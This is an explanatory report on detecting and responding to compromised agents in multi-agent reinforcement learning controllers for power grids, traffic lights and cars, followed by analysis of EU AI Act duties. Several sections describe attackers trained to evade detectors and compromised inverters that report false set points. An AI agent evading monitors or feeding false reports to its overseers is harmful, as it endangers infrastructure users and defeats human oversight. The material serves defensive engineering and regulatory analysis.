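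That trade-off disappeared in a foraging game where five agents collect food on a grid. One attacker did as much harm as the worst attack that ignored the detector, but the team detected it only about 20% of the time. Kazari and colleagues suggest that the agents' observations may have too little in common for one agent to predict another, or that the task may require such precise cooperation that a small change ruins it. For instance, if two agents have to lift something at the same moment, the lift fails if one is slightly late.

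Both reasons could apply to infrastructure. Inverters on separate branches of a feeder observe little in common, and the two-inverter example showed that a modest change in one controller's settings can make a feeder unstable. The table also includes only two evasive attackers per game, and one that balanced harm and caution differently might do better. As part of a wider argument about systems of interacting AI agents, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) warns against relying on detection alone, since some harmful behaviour may look the same as harmless behaviour in all the available data.

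### If the neighbour's action is hidden

The method requires each agent's actions to be visible to at least one other agent. Cars mostly meet this requirement, because a car that can measure its neighbour's position can work out how hard the neighbour is braking. Inverters often don't meet it; the four agents in the microgrid attack study, for example, observed only their own voltage and frequency. A neighbour could report its set point by radio, but a compromised inverter can report a different set point from the one it applies.

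*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) analyses a team that knows its planned actions and their results but not which actions the agents carried out. Sun and Wang construct two situations that produce identical data under the same attack. The team suffers no loss from this attack in either, but in at least one it keeps choosing plans that a worse attack could exploit. For a power grid, this means that an intruder who has so far done only mild harm leaves no evidence of how much more harm is possible.

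Sun and Wang also give a learning method with a guarantee for this case, but it never identifies the compromised agents, so it would not alert anyone. The guarantee weakens with the square root of the number of joint actions. For 38 inverters with five settings each, this is about 2 × 10¹³, which makes the guarantee useless at this scale.

### If normal behaviour changes

The predictions also depend on the assumption that actions follow a normal distribution. Kazari and colleagues checked this by comparing the average score of healthy agents with −d/2, and found a close match in all four games (−2.010 against −2 for the robots). This is weak evidence, because training pushes the average towards −d/2 whatever the true distribution is. If the real actions vary more than predicted, training widens the predicted distribution until its spread matches theirs.

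Detection can fail when a car has to pass either in front of another or behind it. Suppose that, as far as the observer can tell, the car is equally likely to accelerate or brake by 1 m/s². The best-fitting normal distribution has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Accelerating and braking then both score −0.5, exactly the normal mean for d = 1, so an attacker who makes the car accelerate every time it should brake goes undetected. Coasting at 0, which the healthy car never does, gets the highest possible score. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that a central detector may work better in such cases, since it could use the car's own observations to tell which option was right.

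The inverters' normal behaviour also drifts away from the predictions as the loads on a street change. Many neighbours would probably start to look suspicious at once, which would at least suggest a cause other than a single break-in. Updating the agents' software also means retraining the networks that predict their behaviour. If 38 inverters all observe each other, there are up to 1,406 of these networks, or 38 if all the observers of an inverter share one. Sharing barely changed the detector's accuracy in the games, but it only works if the agents have similar kinds of observations.

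### If several agents are compromised

The detector still identified both agents when two were compromised, with an AUC of at least 0.98 in the robot and piston games. But the remaining observers were all uncompromised in these tests, and the team accepted an alarm from any one of them. With that rule, an intruder who controls one inverter could raise a false alarm about any of its healthy neighbours. Requiring two observers to agree would prevent this if only one were compromised, but not if two were working together, and an inverter at the end of a line may have only one neighbour to observe it.

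Murimi (2026), in *BARD-MARL*, tested larger attacks, with 10% to 30% of the traffic lights in a simulated city grid compromised. Each light is an agent that exchanges information with nearby lights. The detector looks for agents whose sequence of situations and actions differs from that of the other agents. It also looks for unusual patterns in which neighbours an agent draws information from. It does not need a prediction for each neighbour, but it collects data from the whole grid.

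With 100 lights, the AUC averaged 0.91 when compromised lights were stuck on one phase and 0.89 when they coordinated on the same phase. It averaged only 0.57 when the attack inverted the lights' observations and 0.54 when it added noise to them. In one of the best conditions, ten lights were compromised, and about eight of the ten that the detector flagged were among them. Murimi had given the detector the number of lights to flag, which an operator would not know. With 25 lights, the overall average AUC was 0.58, hardly better than guessing.

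### A detector that trains against its attacker

A detector can also learn to recognise attacks directly from examples. *Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Proactive False Data Injection Detection* (Chen, Nguyen and Hassanaly, 2024) generates the examples by training an attacker and a detector against each other. The attacker changes the droop coefficient of one inverter at a time in a simulated ten-bus network. A coefficient of −1 makes the inverter amplify frequency deviations instead of damping them. Every 0.06 seconds, the detector compares the network's measured state with a prediction and either names one of the ten buses as the target or reports no attack. The attacker is rewarded for disturbing the frequency and penalised when the detector names the right bus.

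Over five training runs, this detector was right 63% to 77% of the time against the attacker it was trained with, compared with 36% to 61% for a detector pre-trained on artificial attacks. Against a simple attack that held one coefficient at −1, the pre-trained detector did better at every bus except the one the learned attacker had tended to target. The new detector's training had included too few of these simple attacks. It is a common problem that robustness to one attack doesn't carry over to another.

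Chen and colleagues then started the training from the older detector instead of from scratch. The new detector matched or beat the older one on the simple attack, but its accuracy against its own attacker was only 33% to 46%. That attacker had also become more cautious, and the frequency disturbance fell by more than half on average. An operator should prefer the new detector, despite its lower accuracy, if the disturbance is also smaller with other attackers.

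The method needs measurements from every bus in one place, so it requires the central computer that distributed control was meant to avoid. At this checking rate, an accuracy of 77% also means about four wrong answers a second. The figure counts missed attacks, wrong locations and false alarms equally, although they have very different consequences for an operator.

### Finding the agent that failed first

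The first agent to trigger an alarm may not be the compromised one. In the merging study, a car acting on false data braked and made two others brake. If one of those two had reacted more sharply, an observer could easily have flagged it first. *Interpretable Failure Analysis in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shefin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to trace such a failure back to its source.

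The method first monitors how sensitive each agent's policy is to tiny changes in its observations, and the first agent whose sensitivity leaves its normal range becomes the suspect. It then uses the critics from training to check whether another agent caused the suspect's behaviour. The first derivative of agent i's critic measures how strongly agent j's action affects agent i, and the second derivative indicates whether that effect grows or fades as j deviates further. Starting from the suspect, the method traces the strongest growing influence back from agent to agent until it finds no stronger source.

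In one run with five agents, Shefin and colleagues attacked agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 set off the first alarm at step 7, and tracing correctly identified agent 3 as the source. Across six combinations of game and training algorithm, the first agent flagged was the true source in 84.0% to 99.1% of cases, and tracing raised this to between 88.2% and 99.4%. Tracing corrected 40% to 71% of the cases in which a healthy agent was flagged before the true source.

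These teams had only three or five agents, and each failure had a single source. The critic also needs information about the whole system, which distributed agents lack during operation. Shefin and colleagues list detection during operation as future work, so for now the method suits investigating failures afterwards. An investigator of the merging run could use it to identify which car to inspect, but it would not have prevented the crash.

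### After the alarm

Dán argues that safety-critical systems must detect attacks and respond to them, because robustness alone is not enough. In his StarCraft test with one compromised agent, a team that detected the attack and responded won 36% of its games. The best robustly trained team in the comparison, EIR-MAPPO, won 35%, and a team that knew about the attack from the start won 75%. Dán reports only the win rates, so it is unclear whether the first team detected the attack too late or responded poorly.

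The other teams' win rates match those that Kazari and Dán later published for an unfamiliar attacker. BATPAL's win rate against that attacker was 72%. If the tests were the same, adjusting gradually to a suspicion worked twice as well as waiting for an alarm before reacting. The two approaches are compatible, since agents could begin to adapt before they alert an operator.

Whether to disconnect a suspected inverter depends on how often alarms are false. Suppose a feeder has one false alarm every six weeks and one real attack in ten years, which the detector catches. Only about 1.1% of the alarms are then real. If disconnecting an inverter reduces the reward by 5 points and leaving a compromised one connected reduces it by 40, disconnecting is worthwhile only when the probability of an attack is above 5/40, or 12.5%. A milder response that reduces the reward by 0.2 points and prevents half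 the damage is worthwhile above 1%. The operator should therefore start with the milder response and disconnect the inverter only if further evidence supports the alarm.

A milder response than disconnecting a suspect inverter could be to ignore its messages and limit how far it may change its output. Equipment that the intruder doesn't control has to enforce the limit, because a compromised inverter may not obey it. Disconnecting a healthy inverter at noon on a sunny day removes reactive power absorption when the feeder needs it, and the Iberian blackout showed how disconnections can lead to more disconnections. If disconnection were automatic, an attacker could also use a few forged readings to get healthy inverters disconnected one after another.

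Even cutting off communication with flagged agents can do harm. Murimi removed the links to every flagged traffic light without retraining the others. This helped in some conditions but did not meet the study's criteria for success, and in one condition with noisy observations it made traffic significantly worse. The remaining agents had learned to use information from the flagged lights, some of which were healthy.

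A car suspected of being compromised cannot be disconnected at motorway speed, and stopping it in its lane could cause the crash that the alarm was meant to prevent. Many cars stopping at once has already caused problems in San Francisco. The cars around the suspected car can instead leave a larger gap, stop relying on its messages and treat it like an unpredictable human driver. This response does little harm if the alarm is false, but the cars need to practise it in training, including in runs where the suspected car is healthy throughout.

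## What European law requires of AI in infrastructure and vehicles

Training against attackers, watching neighbouring agents and keeping a fallback ready have so far been good engineering practice, but some of this is becoming a legal duty in the European Union. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk systems. Point 2 of its Annex III includes AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to Recital 55, the reason is that a failure could endanger people on a large scale and disrupt ordinary life.

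### What counts as a safety component

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* rewrote the definition of a safety component in July 2026. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of optimisation, efficiency or convenience doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the failure test can include systems that seem unrelated to safety.

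The European Commission's draft guidelines from May 2026 are narrower. According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they require the system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. The organisation using it must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate directive. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles*, 2026).

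### Traffic lights, network slices and inverters

A learned traffic-signal controller is the easiest system to classify. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, lists AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights as high-risk. It also lists systems that give some road users priority, because a malfunction could cause gridlock and delay ambulances, as Waymo's stalled cars did in San Francisco. Software that analyses traffic flow without changing any signals is not classed as high-risk.

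Slicing controllers are probably outside it too, because the draft examples exclude AI that optimises a network, adapts it to customers' needs or predicts its load. A base station is also radio equipment, which could bring it under the Act's separate rules for regulated products. The July amendment rules this out if the equipment needs an outside assessment only for reasons, such as radio spectrum or interference, that don't affect health and safety. The exclusion is hardest to defend for a slice that carries emergency calls, since people could die if the controller gave it too little capacity.

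None of the electricity examples is a voltage controller, but one that manages reactive power for a whole feeder would probably fall in the class if a critical entity uses it. Demand forecasting is outside the class because other systems handle the core safety functions, and a maker could argue the same for a voltage controller on a feeder with ordinary protection equipment. That argument is weak when the protection equipment works by disconnecting plants, because such disconnections helped to cause the Iberian blackout.

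What counts as the "system" is less clear. If each of 38 inverters has its own, the maker can argue that the failure of any one would endanger nobody, but that argument fails if the whole team is one system. The critical-entity condition creates another gap, because a company without that status could manage rooftop inverters with the same software and have none of the high-risk duties. Critical entities don't have to tell the maker about their status, although they can demand compliance when they buy the software.

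The draft examples also include AI that finds anomalies in grid data to support decisions about stability or shutdown, but exclude AI that finds anomalies for a human operator to check. Systems used solely for cybersecurity are outside the class. The detector that Kazari and colleagues designed could arguably fit any of these descriptions.

### The duties in Article 15

Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its main duties correspond fairly well to noise, faults and adversarial manipulation:

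| Duty | Disturbance | Example for 38 inverters | What the Act leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it | Mainly noise | State how closely the team keeps to the voltage limits | Which measure to use, and what result is good enough |
| Be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies | Noise and faults | Cope with a dead sensor, a lost link or a stuck inverter | How many faults at once, and for how long |
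| Limit harmful feedback loops in systems that keep learning | Any of the three | Keep false readings from corrupting later training | How to test a policy that keeps changing |
| Resist manipulation by unauthorised third parties | Adversarial manipulation | Withstand false readings and forged commands | The threat model |

A maker who declared average reward as the only accuracy measure could mislead the operator, because a lower reward didn't mean more voltage violations in Chung and Zhang's tests.

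"Resilience" in Article 15 mostly means what Li and colleagues call robustness. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans but sets no time limit for recovery. It also covers errors caused by interaction with other systems. This is useful for teams of agents, because two healthy inverters that are each stable alone can make a feeder unstable together.

The duty on feedback loops applies only to systems that keep learning after they go on sale or into service. Most of the controllers described so far use a fixed policy in operation, but the slicing agent that Tashman and Cherkaoui tested kept training while it was jammed. A fixed voltage controller can also have a harmful feedback loop, for instance when false readings build up in a running total of past errors, but the other duties cover that problem.

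The attacks listed in Article 15 include tampering with training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. The article requires measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, where appropriate. Robust training alone may therefore not be enough if the operator can't detect an attack. The reference to "unauthorised third parties" is also hard to apply to networks with several owners, because an attacker can be an authorised participant, like the company that sends false reports in the *Rogue Cell* study.

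Under the July amendment, a high-risk system that satisfies the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker still has to show separately that the team of agents can cope with an ordinary sensor fault.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

The Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Makers who follow these standards are legally presumed to comply with the corresponding requirements. The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. A quality management standard can help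 a company organise its testing, but it doesn't specify how far the voltage may deviate when an inverter fails.

The amendment postponed the high-risk duties:

| Systems | Date the duties start |
|---|---|
| Annex III, including infrastructure | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | Compliance by 2 August 2030 |

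These dates don't depend on when the standards appear, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension.

Lawmakers justified the delay by arguing that standards were missing, national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date would have raised costs sharply. This is a reasonable concern for teams of agents, because without shared standards, makers could each devise their own tests and produce results that could not be compared.

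The main argument against the delay is that it lets more untested systems into use permanently. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the delay gave makers 16 more months to qualify for this exemption. It covers the whole type and model, so a maker that sells one voltage controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 15.

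The exemption could also discourage improvements. Suppose a maker finds that its agents fail when one inverter sticks, and can fix this by retraining them. If the retraining counts as a significant design change, the maker must meet all the high-risk duties, so it may leave the old version in place. The amendment doesn't specify when retraining counts as such a change. City traffic lights are less of a concern, because systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

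Some delay was hard to avoid without standards, but the open-ended exemption for existing infrastructure systems is much harder to justify, because lawmakers could have given them all a deadline to comply, as they did for systems intended for public authorities.

### Why cars follow another route

An authority must approve each type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. The AI Act leaves cars largely to this type-approval system, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them directly. According to the European Union's amendment, the laws for such products will include corresponding requirements "in due course", with no deadline for cars. Machinery is also moving to its own rules, but the Commission must have AI requirements for it in place by 2 August 2028.

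For automated driving, the European Union uses United Nations rules alongside its own. UN Regulation No. 157, for example, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without constant supervision by the driver. Because track tests cannot include every traffic situation, the rules for more advanced systems rely increasingly on a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, explains how the design deals with them, and supports its claims with simulations, track tests and road tests. Authorities also examine how the manufacturer manages safety and monitors vehicles after sale.

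A safety case for one type of car may provide little evidence of how several cars behave together. Individual cars can succeed more often than the whole team, as the R-CCMARL cars did. On a real slip road, the cars could come from different manufacturers, and no single manufacturer would have the information to test every combination. A fleet can also fail in ways that a single car can't, as happened in the San Francisco power cut.

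Roadside control would place one team under two sets of rules. The unit that drives cars through an intersection in the design by Yu and colleagues might well be a safety component in road traffic under Annex III, while the cars that carry out its commands would need type approval. If the unit failed during a crossing, the result would depend on both the unit and the cars, so the evidence for each would have to include tests with the other.

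The amendment makes it easier to gather such evidence. EU countries may allow road tests of AI in vehicles before approval, under a plan agreed between the manufacturer and the authority. Those that do must also remove practical obstacles to using public infrastructure, which could help researchers test cars and roadside units together.

### Inverter standards and advice for operators

Inverters in Europe follow European and national grid codes. These codes have similar aims to the US connection standards IEEE 1547, which applies to solar panels, batteries and other generators on distribution networks, and IEEE 2800, which applies to large inverter-based plants on the transmission grid.

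To test an inverter against IEEE 1547, a laboratory connects it to a simulated grid and checks that it stays connected through brief disturbances, disconnects when it should and adjusts its reactive power to the voltage as its settings require. IEEE 2800 applies similar requirements to whole plants, which are too large for a laboratory, so engineers also rely on computer models and measurements on site.

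These tests are useful, but they don't show how a team of learned agents would respond to false readings. Testing inverters one at a time also can't show whether they are stable together.

In December 2025, CISA and its partner agencies published voluntary guidance on AI in operational technology, aimed at operators. It advises them to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a task needs it, set up governance and testing, and build in human oversight and fail-safes. It doesn't set a minimum test result for a team of inverters. The guidance is most useful before a purchase, when an operator can still choose a simpler controller.

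### An application for a learned voltage controller

Suppose a company wants to sell a new team of 38 learned inverter controllers to a grid operator that is a critical entity. It sells the first one after 2 December 2027, so no exemption applies, and it treats the team as a single high-risk system. The company would need roughly this evidence:

| Evidence | Agreed test for a team of agents? |
|---|---|
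| Description of the agents, their purpose and the feeder they control | No test needed |
| Training method, simulator and data | **None** for how closely the simulator must match the feeder |
| Analysis of hazards | **None** for failures among healthy inverters |
| Accuracy in normal operation | Voltage limits exist, but there is **no agreed measure** of team performance |
| Performance with noise, dead sensors, lost links and stuck inverters | **None** |
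| Performance with false readings, forged messages or a compromised inverter | **None** |
| Safeguards against harmful feedback loops, if the agents keep learning | **None** |
| Human oversight and fallback control | **None** for switching all the inverters at once |
| Plan for monitoring the controllers after sale | Commission guidance is due by 2 September 2027 |

The operator would also want connection test results for the inverters, which existing grid rules cover.

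The company could fill some of the gaps with published methods. A stability proof like the one by Feng and colleagues would be good evidence for normal operation, provided the measurements are correct and the inverters stay connected. The noise and fault tests could reasonably start with the 13 disturbances that Li and colleagues used, with lost and forged messages added.

The manipulation test would be the easiest to get wrong. A company that used only an attack trained on its own team of agents could accurately report that the voltage stayed within limits, yet miss a stronger attack trained on a different controller, like the one Shereen and colleagues found.

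The company would probably judge its own evidence, though an outside assessor might notice the missing test. Among the uses listed in Annex III, the Act currently provides for outside assessment only of biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. The amendment creates a category of expertise for assessors of AI systems that "learn from their environment", which fits reinforcement learning well, but those assessors would not normally review infrastructure controllers under Annex III.

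A harmonised standard could correct much of this by requiring makers to test their systems against attacks trained on several different controllers and to report the worst result. It could also require them to test each feeder layout with the number of inverters it will have, because a team that is stable with six inverters may not be stable with 38.
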